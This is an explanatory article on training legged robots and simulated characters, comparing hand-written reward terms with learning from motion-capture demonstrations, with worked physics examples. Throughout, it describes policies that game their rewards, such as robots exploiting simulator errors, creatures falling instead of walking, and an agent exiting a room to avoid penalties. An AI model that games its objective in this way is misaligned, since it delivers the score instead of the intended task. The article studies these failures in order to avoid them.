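# Why learning from demonstrations can beat reinforcement learning on a hand-designed reward when the learned behaviour is jerky, odd or wasteful

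## What exactly is being compared?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called a reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers usually train legged robots in simulation, then copy the finished controller to hardware. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, gave a simulated four-legged robot a reward based only on how closely the robot matched a commanded speed and rate of turn. By that measure the training worked, since the robot averaged 1.22 metres per second when commanded to move at 1.2. But it moved by vibrating its feet against the ground at high speed and with large motor torques, and the researchers kept that controller in simulation because the motion was too violent for a real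 robot.

This is an extreme case of a common problem. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), an article by researchers who train animated characters, lists jittering, lopsided gaits and excessive limb movement among the usual artefacts of reinforcement learning. Broadly, engineers can either add reward terms that penalise vibration, high torque and other unwanted behaviour, or train the controller to imitate recordings of an animal or a person doing the task acceptably. Escontrela and colleagues took the second approach with 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, and the resulting controller ran on the real robot. The question is when and why recordings work better than hand-written reward terms.

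### Policies, rewards and returns

At any moment the robot is in some *state*: its joint angles, its speed, the tilt of its body. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to an *action*. For Escontrela and colleagues the policy was a small neural network that ran thirty times a second. It took in joint angles, joint velocities, orientation and previous actions, and put out a target angle for each joint. A simple feedback controller at the joint then converted the target into a torque. Peng (2021), in *Acquiring Motor Skills Through Motion Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule for a hinge joint:

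$$f = k_p(\hat{q} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second damps the joint's motion.

Each action leads to a new state and a *reward* $r_t$, a single number. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected *discounted return*:

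$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is the sum of the rewards over a run of $T$ steps, averaged over many runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the policy acts thirty times a second, a reward one second away counts for $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74, of an immediate one. Most work on robot and character motion searches for a policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO tries actions with some randomness, estimates which did better than average for the state the robot was in, and makes those actions somewhat more likely. The designer's preferences affect this search only through $r_t$.

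A reward for speed alone can be very short. The one in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), where a simulated rat must hold a target speed $v^*$ along one axis, is

$$r_t = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|v_t^x - v^*|}{v^*}\right)$$

It equals 1 at the target speed and falls to 0 at a standstill or at twice the target. A trotting rat and a rat hopping on one leg would earn the same score if they moved forward at the same speed. That makes it a pure *task reward*, one that covers what the machine should achieve. A *style reward* covers how it should go about it. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, write the total as a weighted sum of the two:

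$$r_t = w^G r_t^G + w^S r_t^S$$

with $G$ for the goal and $S$ for the style. The task half tends to be easy to write. The style half is hard, and it can come from either of the two remedies. Escontrela and colleagues took one version from earlier robotics work: thirteen hand-written terms, including penalties on motor torque, on abrupt changes from one action to the next, on vertical bobbing and on hard contacts. They learned the other version from the dog.

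Engineers call the practice of adding terms *reward shaping*, and the phrase covers two quite different aims. One is to speed up learning with hints, such as a small bonus for getting closer to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this practice to hints of the wrong mathematical form. The safe form is a difference in "potential" between successive states,

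$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over a long run the discounted sum of these bonuses telescopes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started, so no choice of behaviour can change it and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from simple rescaling, any other change to the reward may make a different policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

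The other aim is to change how the robot moves, which the safe form cannot do. Without a torque penalty, the vibrating policy was optimal or close to it, so the penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal. This also means that a badly chosen penalty can favour a policy that does the task poorly. A reward is *under-specified* if it scores behaviour the designer would reject at least as high as acceptable behaviour, as the vibrating robot's reward did.

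### What a demonstration contains

A *demonstration* is a recording of the task done acceptably. For body motion, it usually comes from motion capture, which records the positions of points on the body over time. Escontrela and colleagues first fitted a dog's movements to their robot's proportions, which is called *retargeting*. They solved for the joint angles that would put the robot's limbs in the right places, and calculated velocities from the differences between successive frames. An artist can also draw the poses by hand when motion capture is impossible, as Robohub describes for a Tyrannosaurus.

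This produces a sequence of states without the motor commands. Peng points out that the forces a person applies at each joint while walking are extremely hard to record, and that they would probably not work on a robot anyway, because its build differs from a person's. Some demonstrations do include actions. For example, when a person steers a robot arm by remote control, the log can store each command with the observation that prompted it.

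*Imitation learning* is the general name for training a policy to resemble demonstrations. Its most direct version, *behaviour cloning*, treats the matter as ordinary supervised learning. Given recorded pairs of observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\min_\pi \; -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

There is no reward or trial and error. Peng and colleagues note that the formula can't be applied directly to motion capture because the $a_i$ are unknown.

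### Two sources for one objective

Researchers who want a robot to move like a recorded dog mostly build a reward from the recordings and then run reinforcement learning on it. The reward may measure how far the robot's pose is from the recorded pose at each instant (a *tracking reward*), or it may come from a classifier trained to tell recorded motion from the policy's motion (an *adversarial motion prior*, or AMP). Either way, the robot still learns by trial and error, usually with PPO.

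This makes "imitation versus reinforcement learning" a misleading name for the comparison. Escontrela and colleagues trained policies on one velocity-tracking task with no style reward, with the thirteen hand-written terms, and with the reward learned from the dog. The policies differed mainly in where the style part of their objective came from. Behaviour cloning is the exception, because it also changes the optimiser.

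| Method | What determines the manner of moving | How the policy learns | Needs recorded actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning, task reward only | Nothing in the reward | Trial and error | No |
| Plain reinforcement learning with hand-written style terms | Formulas written by an engineer | Trial and error | No |
| Tracking reward | A particular recorded motion | Trial and error | No |
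| Adversarial motion prior | A collection of recorded motions | Trial and error | No |
| Behaviour cloning | The demonstrator's actions | Supervised prediction | Yes |

Recent humanoid work mostly combines the sources that the table separates. *PhysHSI* (2025), on robots that interact with objects around them, adds up a task reward, a hand-written penalty on excessive torque and joint speed, and a style reward learned from data. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) relies more on hand-written terms, which cover speed, smoothness, posture, energy and falls, and adds a learned style reward to them. In practice, the choice is often about how many hand-written terms the data can replace, and few teams replace all of them.

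The learned part depends on human judgement too. People pick the clips and set the weights, which for the dog were 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. Peng and colleagues also chose by hand which motion features their classifier would receive, including joint rotations and the positions of hands and feet.

Data can also shape behaviour by routes other than the reward, so a comparison that credits everything to the reward is incomplete. Escontrela and colleagues started each simulated run of their dog-trained policy from a pose drawn at random from the recordings, so the policy had help with exploration as well as a different objective. The rat's reward is the pure speed formula above, but its policy works through a motion model that the researchers had already trained and then frozen. Its objective is hand-written, but much of the way it moves comes from the motion model.

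*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives a common view in the field of the trade-off, which is that reward shaping takes expertise and a lot of engineering effort, while imitation depends on the quality and coverage of the recordings.

### Odd, wasteful or destructive

The vibrating robot looked wrong, used far too much energy and would probably have damaged itself. Each of these problems can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest. People often treat them as one problem because fast shaking at high torque causes all three at once.

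Looking wrong is the hardest to define. *Naturalness* is how closely behaviour matches what an observer expects of someone doing the task, so it depends on what the task is. Peng and colleagues trained some of their characters to walk like zombies, for which a smooth, symmetrical stride would have been a failure. They describe finding a numerical measure of naturalness as a long-standing problem in animation. Symmetry and low effort are useful proxies, but they do not suit every behaviour and need rebalancing from task to task. Motion can also look odd without shaking or necessarily wearing out a motor. When Peng and colleagues rewarded a simulated character for hitting a target with a ball but gave it no reference motion, it learned to run towards the target instead of throwing the ball.

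Waste has a standard measure, the *cost of transport*. *Embodied Design for Enhanced Flipper-Based Locomotion in Complex Terrains* (2024) gives it in two equivalent forms:

$$\text{COT} = \frac{P}{m g v} = \frac{E}{m g d}$$

Cost of transport is power divided by the product of weight and speed, or equivalently energy divided by the product of weight and distance. The units cancel, so it can be used to compare machines of different sizes, and lower is better. Machine Design's *They walk like men* (2005) reports that a walking robot built at Cornell University weighed about 13 kg and used roughly 11 watts. At an assumed speed of 0.4 metres per second, that gives $11 / (13 \times 9.81 \times 0.4) \approx 0.22$. At that speed, walking ten metres would take about as much energy as lifting the robot 2.2 metres.

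The result depends on whether the formula uses electrical or mechanical power. *The Duke Humanoid* (2024) explains that simulators do not directly provide the electrical power a real robot would draw, so researchers use the mechanical power of the motors instead. Escontrela and colleagues do this too, adding up torque times joint speed wherever the product is positive. The mechanical figure can be much lower than the total. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) gives a mechanical figure of 0.055 for the Cornell robot, about a quarter of the 0.22 above, so a mechanical figure from one paper is not comparable with an electrical figure from another.

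The mechanical version also omits the energy a motor uses to hold a joint still under load. The joint speed is zero, so the motor does no mechanical work, but it still draws current. A robot standing on bent knees can look normal while it drains its battery. The cost of transport is also undefined at zero speed, so it can't be used to assess the behaviour of the Duke robot's baseline policy, which stepped on the spot when commanded to stay put.

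A robot can waste energy without damaging anything. The same 2012 work gives an estimated mechanical cost of transport of 1.6 for Asimo, Honda's walking humanoid, against 0.05 for a person. Asimo's figure is about thirty times higher, even though the robot often served as the example of the state of the art. Waste may be more closely linked to appearance than to damage. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, reported that three robots designed around the natural swing of their limbs used less energy than other powered robots and also walked more naturally.

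The clearest case of a movement that looks normal but can damage the robot comes from imitation learning. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot version of Disney's animated snowman, trained to follow artists' animations. The robot has a heavy head on a slim neck, with small motors inside a costume. In one test it looked upwards and slowly turned its head from side to side, closely following the animation. One neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to save the motor. A motor's heating grows with the square of its torque, even when nothing moves. After the team added a hand-written penalty tied to an 80 °C limit, the robot made the same movement for an hour and the motor settled at about 77 °C, though the policy followed the animation a little less exactly near the limit.

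Olaf's feet had a similar problem. They hit the ground hard as it walked, and another hand-written penalty cut the average noise by 13.5 decibels while the walk stayed close to the animation. Olaf is unusual, since most robots do not carry such a large head on such small motors. Still, an animation contains no motor temperatures or contact forces, so copying it more exactly would not have protected the neck or softened the steps.

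## Why does a policy trained on a hand-written reward move strangely?

The best-known examples came from DeepMind in July 2017. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, wanted to find out whether a simple reward could produce complicated skills if the terrain varied enough. They trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker that could move only within a vertical plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid) on randomly generated courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and overhead platforms. The humanoid's reward at each step was

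$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\|u\|^2 + 0.02$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $v_y$ is sideways speed, $y$ is the distance from the middle of the track, and $u$ is the list of motor commands. Forward speed stopped earning extra reward above a cap $v_{\max}$, usually 4 metres per second. The final 0.02 is a small reward for not having fallen. The formula therefore rewarded speed but also mildly penalised effort. The other two bodies had similar formulas. None of the formulas had terms for jumping, crouching or turning, but all of these skills emerged. The two-legged walker learned to clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself.

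The humanoid's movement drew a different reaction. Cosmos' *Watch an artificial intelligence learn to walk* (2017) called the result "as impressive as it is goofy", and Futurism's *DeepMind Has Taught an AI to Do Something Quite Remarkable* described the results as often extremely funny. Heess and colleagues wrote of "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". In DeepMind's announcement of the work, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) acknowledged that movements learned from scratch often do not look human. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, reported the same tendency for simple rewards in general and turned to recordings of people.

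The roboticists Bellegarda and Byl say in *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* that the humanoid's flailing arms are probably a *local optimum*, a behaviour that small changes only make worse even though a better one exists. This is one of several possible explanations. It also has to account for the several humanoid policies that Heess and colleagues obtained on every terrain, which performed well and looked good despite being trained with the same simple kind of reward.

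### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a motor has to slide a 1 kg mass one metre along a frictionless rail, starting and ending at rest, with at most 4 newtons of force. The reward is 1 if the mass is at rest at the one-metre mark after 1.25 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

One solution that earns a reward of 1 is to push at full force for half a second, brake at full force for half a second, and wait. The mass accelerates at 4 m/s², reaches 2 m/s at the halfway point and stops at the mark after one second. Another solution earns the same reward but uses the whole 1.25 seconds, with a force that starts at 3.84 newtons forwards and falls steadily until it is 3.84 newtons backwards.

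They differ a lot in effort. A convenient measure is squared acceleration summed over time. For the full-force trip this is $4^2 \times 1 = 16$. For the gentler one, the position over a trip of length $T$ is

$$x(t) = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 - 2\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^3$$

Differentiating twice gives the acceleration, and summing its square gives the effort:

$$a(t) = \frac{6}{T^2}\left(1 - \frac{2t}{T}\right), \qquad \int_0^T a(t)^2\,dt = \frac{12}{T^3}$$

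With $T = 1.25$ this is about 6.1, the lowest possible value for a trip that takes that long. Motor heating follows the same square law, so the full-force trip produces about 2.6 times as much heat for the same reward. Many other motions also earn 1, including some that wobble on the way. Because they all earn the same reward, which one the policy learns depends on the search algorithm, its random starting point and the details of the simulator.

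The same reasoning applies to the humanoid's arms. Simulators often scale commands so that 1 means full effort. If Heess and colleagues did this, the penalty for thrashing an arm with three motors at full effort would be $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$ per step. An extra 0.06 metres per second of forward speed would roughly offset that penalty, and the humanoid could earn nearly 4 per step from speed. So flailing could raise the total reward if it improved balance or momentum even slightly, and if it had no effect, the penalty was still too weak to remove much of it.

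### When full force is the best answer

If the mass's reward is changed to subtract a point for every second before the mass arrives, the full-force trip loses 1 point and the gentle one loses 1.25. The two trips tied before, but rewarding only speed makes the more wasteful full-force trip score higher. The gentle pattern can't be sped up to match it, because finishing in one second would take a peak force of 6 newtons and the limit is 4.

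Control engineers call this kind of solution *bang-bang* because it always applies full force in one direction or the other. Discounting can make it optimal even when the reward has no explicit term for speed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and thirty steps a second, a bonus for arriving after 1.25 seconds is worth about 7% less than the same bonus after one second, so a reward given only for getting the mass to its target also favours getting it there sooner.

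Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, give the general argument. They consider systems where the command $a$, between −1 and 1, enters the equations of motion linearly. At each moment the best command maximises

$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big)$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$ and $c(a)$ is the penalty on the command $a$. The function $f$ describes how the state changes on its own, $g$ describes how the command changes it, and $p$ measures how much future reward a small change in the state would bring. Without a penalty, $a$ appears only in the term $p^{\top}g(s)\,a$, which is a straight line in $a$. The highest point of a sloping line is at one of its ends, so the best command is −1 or 1. If the line is flat, this argument doesn't determine the command. A penalty on the square of the command bends the line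 into a curve whose peak can lie between −1 and 1.

This result applies to idealised systems in continuous time, so Seyde and colleagues also tested trained policies. A policy normally draws each motor command from a bell curve over the available range. They replaced this with a weighted coin toss between the two extremes, and trained both versions with four different algorithms on standard simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole. With a few exceptions, the coin-toss policies scored about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies could choose any command, but they mostly ended up choosing the extremes too, especially on the walker, the four-legged robot and a task of spinning an object with a finger.

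A policy might end up at the extremes only because large commands help it explore. To check, Seyde and colleagues trained a coin-toss policy to copy a finished ordinary policy, so the copy didn't have to explore. It did well on every task except the humanoid, whose reward included a penalty on commands. With such a penalty, the theory predicts something other than bang-bang control. This also fits the ordinary policy's behaviour on the pole-balancing task with a penalty on commands, where it used extreme commands to swing the pole up quickly, then commands close to zero to hold it there.

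These results suggest that jerky motor commands are a normal consequence of rewards that do not penalize them. They are weaker evidence that the motion itself looks jerky. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the inertia of a robot's body smooths out sudden changes in force, which may be why the coin-toss policies coped about as well as the others with sensor noise and delays in simulation. On a real machine, the sudden changes still use energy and wear out the hardware.

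### Errors in the simulator

The physics in the example of the mass on the rail is exact, but a robot simulator advances in small time steps and has to approximate contact between bodies. These approximations give a policy more ways to earn reward without moving sensibly.

*Digital evolution* copies and varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best. It is a different search method from reinforcement learning, but it can exploit simulator errors in a similar way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by Cheney and colleagues with soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact.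 The simulator then pushed them out with a large upward force, which added energy with no physical source, and the robots vibrated across the floor at speed. The researchers stopped this by adding damping at the ground, setting a minimum size and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

In an earlier case, Karl Sims's simulated swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts fast enough to cause errors in the simulator, which approximated motion in time steps. In both cases, fast shaking helped only because the simulated physics was wrong.

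Modern policies can do something similar. Escontrela and colleagues write that a legged robot rewarded for forward speed often learns to flail its limbs or strike the ground hard, movements that depend on inaccuracies in the simulation. Their vibrating quadruped resembles the soft robots, but the resemblance alone doesn't show how much of its speed came from simulator error.

Motors are the other weak point, because a simple simulator may deliver whatever torque the policy commands, instantly and at any speed. The joints of Robosimian, the four-limbed NASA robot that Bellegarda and Byl simulated, can turn at no more than 1 radian per second, so swinging a limb through half a circle takes over three seconds. A policy that relied on fast flailing would not work on the robot. Bellegarda and Byl avoided the problem by letting the policy make small changes to each joint's target position instead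 of commanding torque.

Robohub notes that more realistic models of muscles and bodies can make movement more natural, but that they are very hard to build and the results may still look unnatural. Even in an accurate simulator, the full-force trip along the rail would still get the higher score.

### The first gait that works

In the cases above, the strange motion scores at least as well as the ordinary one, but training often gets stuck on a strange motion that scores worse. A policy learns from data it generates itself, so once it does one thing consistently, it gathers little information about anything else.

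Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah that learned to travel on its back. The reward was its forward speed. Irpan offers what he calls his best guess at how it happened:

- Early random movements showed that falling forwards earned more than standing still, so the runner began to fall forwards every time.
- From there, one burst of large force turned the fall into a flip, which earned a little more, and flipping became the new habit.
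- The runner now kept landing on its back. Learning to wriggle forwards from that position took fewer changes than learning to get up and run.

Each step raised the score, but the result was far from the best available. Irpan's other example is a two-part arm that was supposed to reach for a target. Its random initial settings produced commands near the maximum, so it spun at high speed. It would have had to try several slowing commands in a row to discover anything better, and in that run it never did. Extreme commands can therefore come from the random initial settings rather than from the reward.

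Some strange solutions are also easier to find. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes small two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently left and right, which needs a delicate balance between the two wheels. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. The researchers found that an extremely large share of the possible settings produced spinning, so a search that started at random was likely to find it first.

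Heess and colleagues found that humanoid runs with the same settings but different random seeds produced very different gaits. Some of the gaits also differed in how fast they were learned and how well they finally scored, which suggests that the weaker ones were local optima. Others scored about the same, which suggests that they were alternative solutions the reward did not distinguish. Bellegarda and Byl may therefore be right about the flailing arms, but a video isn't enough to tell. Testing their explanation would require comparing the scores of policies that flail with those of policies that don't.

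Their own robot, Robosimian, had passive wheels on its limbs and had to skate forwards as fast as possible. When the policy controlled all 28 joints separately, the robot sank close to the ground and waved one rear limb in the air while it skated on the other three. When the policy controlled only the positions and angles of the wheels, within limits the researchers had chosen, the robot scored much higher. The reward was the same, so waving a limb was not the best way to earn it. Training with all 28 joints therefore seems to have failed to find a better way of moving, although the narrower choice of commands also ruled out many odd postures in advance.

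Imitation can get stuck too. Robohub describes a character rewarded for tracking a recorded backflip. When every run started from the same standing position, the character learned to hop backwards instead of flipping. Starting some runs from mid-air poses fixed this, because the character could then discover that the later parts of the flip earned high rewards.

### Settings outside the reward

The backflip also depended on when a run ended. If the simulation continued after the character fell, the character spent most of its training struggling on the floor and learned to imitate the flip lying down. Rules such as when to end a run are usually part of the *environment*, the simulated world used for training, and they can change behaviour as much as a reward term does.

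Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, studied several such settings on standard simulated bodies. One was the survival bonus, a constant reward for every time step without a fall. The bonus is part of the reward, but its effect depends on the rule that ends a run after a fall. With no bonus, a two-legged walker learned to fall forwards. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without walking, since standing still already earned a high reward. A bonus of 1 produced the best walking. Standing still was especially easy to learn when the policy commanded joint angles instead of torques, because one fixed set of angles was enough to hold the pose.

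Irpan repeats a story he heard from a colleague about a similar mistake. An agent had to navigate a room, and the run ended without penalty if it left. It lost points for most of what happened inside the room, so it learned to leave immediately.

*Torque limits* have a more direct effect on style, because a stronger motor makes the optimal motion for a speed reward more violent. If the limit on the rail were 16 newtons instead of 4, the fastest trip would take half a second and its effort would be $16^2 \times 0.5 = 128$, eight times the earlier value. Reda and colleagues warn that high limits tend to produce unnatural movement, but they also cite experiments by Abdolhosseini in which higher limits led to higher scores and policies could not learn to walk when the limit was too low. They suggest starting with strong motors, so that the policy can find a workable gait, and gradually weakening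 them during training.

The *control frequency*, or how often the policy issues a new command, also matters. The simulator that Reda and colleagues used accepted 60 commands a second. Two simpler bodies scored best at that rate, while the humanoid did best when it held each command for three or four steps, or 20 or 15 commands a second. These are differences in reward, so they don't show which gaits looked better. But the frequency does limit how fast a policy can jitter. Shaking a joint back and forth takes at least two commands, so a policy can switch a command back and forth up to 30 times a second at 60 commands a second, but only 7.5 times at 15.

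Engineers can use settings outside the reward to require good style. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021) describes a task in which a small humanoid robot is rewarded for walking forwards or backwards. A filter smooths every command before it reaches the joints, to reduce jerk, and the run ends if the robot's hips tilt more than 15 degrees from upright. A reader who looked only at the reward would wrongly conclude that smoothness and posture had emerged on their own. Similarly, Heess and colleagues tried ending a humanoid's run when its head came within 0.9 metres of its feet, or when its head came within 1.1 metres of the ground, and either rule excludes crawling whatever the reward.

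### Is strange motion wrong?

In 1994, Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them on their average speed over ten seconds. Instead of developing legs, they grew tall and stiff and fell over. Falling moved them quickly for long enough to score well, because Sims had measured only speed, not whether they walked. He fixed this by letting each creature topple and settle before he started measuring.

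Whether the behaviour is wrong, and in what sense, depends on the cause. A policy that exploits errors in the simulator will fail on any real machine. HalfCheetah on its back scores lower than it would with a proper run, so more training might fix it. Driving the mass along the rail at full force is correct if speed is all that matters, and more training would only make the policy produce that violent motion more reliably. Anyone who dislikes the motion wants something besides speed, such as a cooler motor.

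Strange motion can also be a solution the researchers had not thought of. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues wanted to prepare for damage. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, so that a robot with a broken leg would have alternatives. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground, which the team assumed was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, a simulated arm took five times as long as usual to learn to reach its targets. A bug had disabled its main motor, so the arm had learned to turn by drawing its elbow back slowly and whipping it round, and the momentum carried its whole body towards the target.

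Neither solution looks natural, but that hardly matters for a damaged machine. A style reward learned from recordings of the six-legged robot's normal walk would have given the elbow gait a low score.

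## What does it cost to repair the reward term by term?

In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) wanted a single policy that would let Digit, a two-legged robot, stand, walk and turn on command and keep its balance when pushed. When they rewarded a simulated Digit only for following commands, it learned to hop. They listed the reward terms that earlier studies had used, trained policies with some of them, and added more terms based on how the robot moved. Adding terms this way is *reward patching*, which engineers often call whack-a-mole.

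The first three terms measured how well the robot's speed, heading and tilt matched the command. Jumping forwards with both feet satisfied all three. The team found five changes that each produced walking instead: rewarding a steady body height, rewarding steps that kept time with a clock, adjusting the randomness of exploration, rewarding transitions in foot contact, and rewarding the robot for having exactly one foot on the ground. They chose the last because it was the most reliable, restricted the robot least and needed no tuning.

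Even this simple term needed two exceptions. A walker briefly has both feet on the ground between steps, so Digit still earned the reward if it had been on one foot at any time in the last 0.2 seconds. When the command was to stand, it earned the reward whatever its feet were doing. Rewarding two feet on the ground during standing would have penalised the steps a robot has to take to recover from a push, and would have encouraged it to stop in the nearest two-footed stance instead of the most stable one.

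These four terms were enough to train a policy that stood and walked in simulation. The team added eight more to improve the robot's style and help the policy work on the real machine:

| Added term | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Body height | Height that changes between commands |
| Time each foot spends in the air | Steps that are too quick |
| Foot orientation | Feet that do not point straight ahead |
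| Foot position | Odd stances |
| Arm position | Unwanted arm movements, which can make the robot hit itself |
| Body acceleration | Jerky movement of the body |
| Change in action | Abrupt changes in motor commands |
| Torque | Excessive effort |

At each footfall, the air-time term adds one point for every second the foot was off the ground and subtracts 0.4 points. A step with 0.3 seconds in the air therefore lowers the reward by 0.1 points, and one with 0.5 seconds raises it by 0.1. Van Marum and colleagues suspect that the quick steps were a local optimum. They do not know whether the style terms were necessary because the first four terms left something out, or because training failed to find the best policy for those four. In the second case, a better algorithm might make some of the repairs unnecessary.

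The team then tested the policy on the real Digit. To push it in a repeatable way, they tied a rope to the robot, hung a weight from the rope and released it after a set time. The policy failed some of these tests, and in a few cases it handled a stronger push better than a weaker one. This time they left the reward alone and changed the pushes in the simulator. The original pushes lasted 20 milliseconds at 200 to 800 newtons. The new ones lasted 200 to 500 milliseconds at no more than 200 newtons, closer to those in the test. The retrained policy stayed upright in every trial.

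Other faults remained. When commanded to walk at 1 metre per second, the first policy averaged 1.13 on the real robot, although it had been slightly too slow in simulation. It also stomped, and it used more energy per metre than the manufacturer's controller. Van Marum and colleagues estimate that it wasted at least 33 joules per metre. The reward already had a torque term, but its weight was among the lowest. The researchers suspect that the policy stomped because it was always braced for a push, in which case training for balance had made walking less efficient. They proposed putting more emphasis on small contact forces in the next version of the reward.

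### Thirteen terms for a four-legged robot

The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues compared with their dog recordings came from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. Escontrela and colleagues list thirteen style terms and two terms for following commands. Rudin and colleagues count only nine terms in total, so the longer list is probably an extended version. Its style terms fall into five groups:

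| Fault | Terms that suppress it |
|---|---|
| Bobbing, rocking and leaning | Penalties on vertical speed, on the rate of roll and pitch, and on tilt |
| Shaking and wasted effort | Penalties on torque, on joint acceleration and on changes between successive actions |
| Demands that the hardware cannot meet | Penalties for passing the lower joint limits, the upper joint limits and the torque limits |
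| Crashes and hard impacts | Penalties for collisions with anything but the feet, for ending a run early and for large contact forces |
| Short, shuffling steps | A reward for the time each foot spends in the air |

The last term is the only one of the thirteen that adds points. Rudin and colleagues included it because longer steps looked better. Most of the penalties also have a practical purpose, such as protecting the motors or preventing falls.

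The weights range from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for passing a joint limit, a factor of 40 million. Much of this difference comes from the units. A joint that shakes can accelerate at hundreds of radians per second squared but can pass its limit by only a fraction of a radian, so a small weight doesn't mean the designer cared less about the fault. To know how strongly a term affects training, an engineer has to multiply its weight by the typical size of the quantity it measures. That size differs between robots and changes during training as the motion becomes smoother.

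### The right size for a penalty

The 1 kg mass on a rail needs only one style penalty, but even its weight is hard to set. Suppose that each run lasts 2 seconds and that the mass loses one point per second until it arrives. It also loses $\lambda$ times its effort, again measured by squared acceleration. For the gentlest one-metre trip of length $T$, the total cost is

$$C(T) = T + \frac{12\lambda}{T^3}$$

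A slow trip loses more points for time, and a fast trip loses more for effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$$1 - \frac{36\lambda}{T^4} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^* = (36\lambda)^{1/4}, \qquad C(T^*) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,T^*$$

This formula applies only when $\lambda$ is at least 0.0625. With a smaller penalty, the gentle trip would take less than 1.22 seconds, and its peak force of $6/T^2$ newtons would exceed the motor's limit of 4. The best policy then runs the motor at its limit for at least part of the trip.

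There is also an upper limit on $\lambda$, above which the best policy is to stand still. A mass that never moves loses 2 points for time and nothing for effort, so moving is better only if $\tfrac{4}{3}T^*$ is less than 2. This requires a trip of less than 1.5 seconds, which means a $\lambda$ below about 0.14.

The usable weights therefore span a factor of only 2.25. If an engineer starts with a $\lambda$ of about 0.068, which gives a trip of 1.25 seconds, and raises the penalty in small steps, the trips will get slightly slower, up to 1.5 seconds, and then there will be no movement at all. The engineer cannot tell from the slower trips that the next increase will keep the mass from moving.

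The range of $\lambda$ that works also depends on how far away the target is. For a target $d$ metres away, the effort is $12d^2/T^3$. The lower limit on $\lambda$ stays at 0.0625, but the upper limit becomes about $0.14/d^2$, and the two meet at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, no value of $\lambda$ produces a gentle trip, because any penalty small enough to make moving worthwhile also leaves the motor at its limit. The weight that worked well at one metre would make the mass stand still if the target were two metres away.

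Adding a 1-point bonus for arriving would help by raising the upper limit for the one-metre trip to about 0.67. But the designer would then have to choose two numbers, and the best range for one would depend on the other.

Simulations of the human body can have the same problem. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025) trained 60 policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the correct button with penalties for distance from it and for effort. The researchers varied the formulas and weights.

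With a high effort weight, the arm pressed only the buttons nearest its starting position, much as the mass stays still when the target is too far away. With a lower weight, it pressed all four buttons. With an even lower weight, it became less consistent and missed the red button more often. This happened with all four effort formulas tested.

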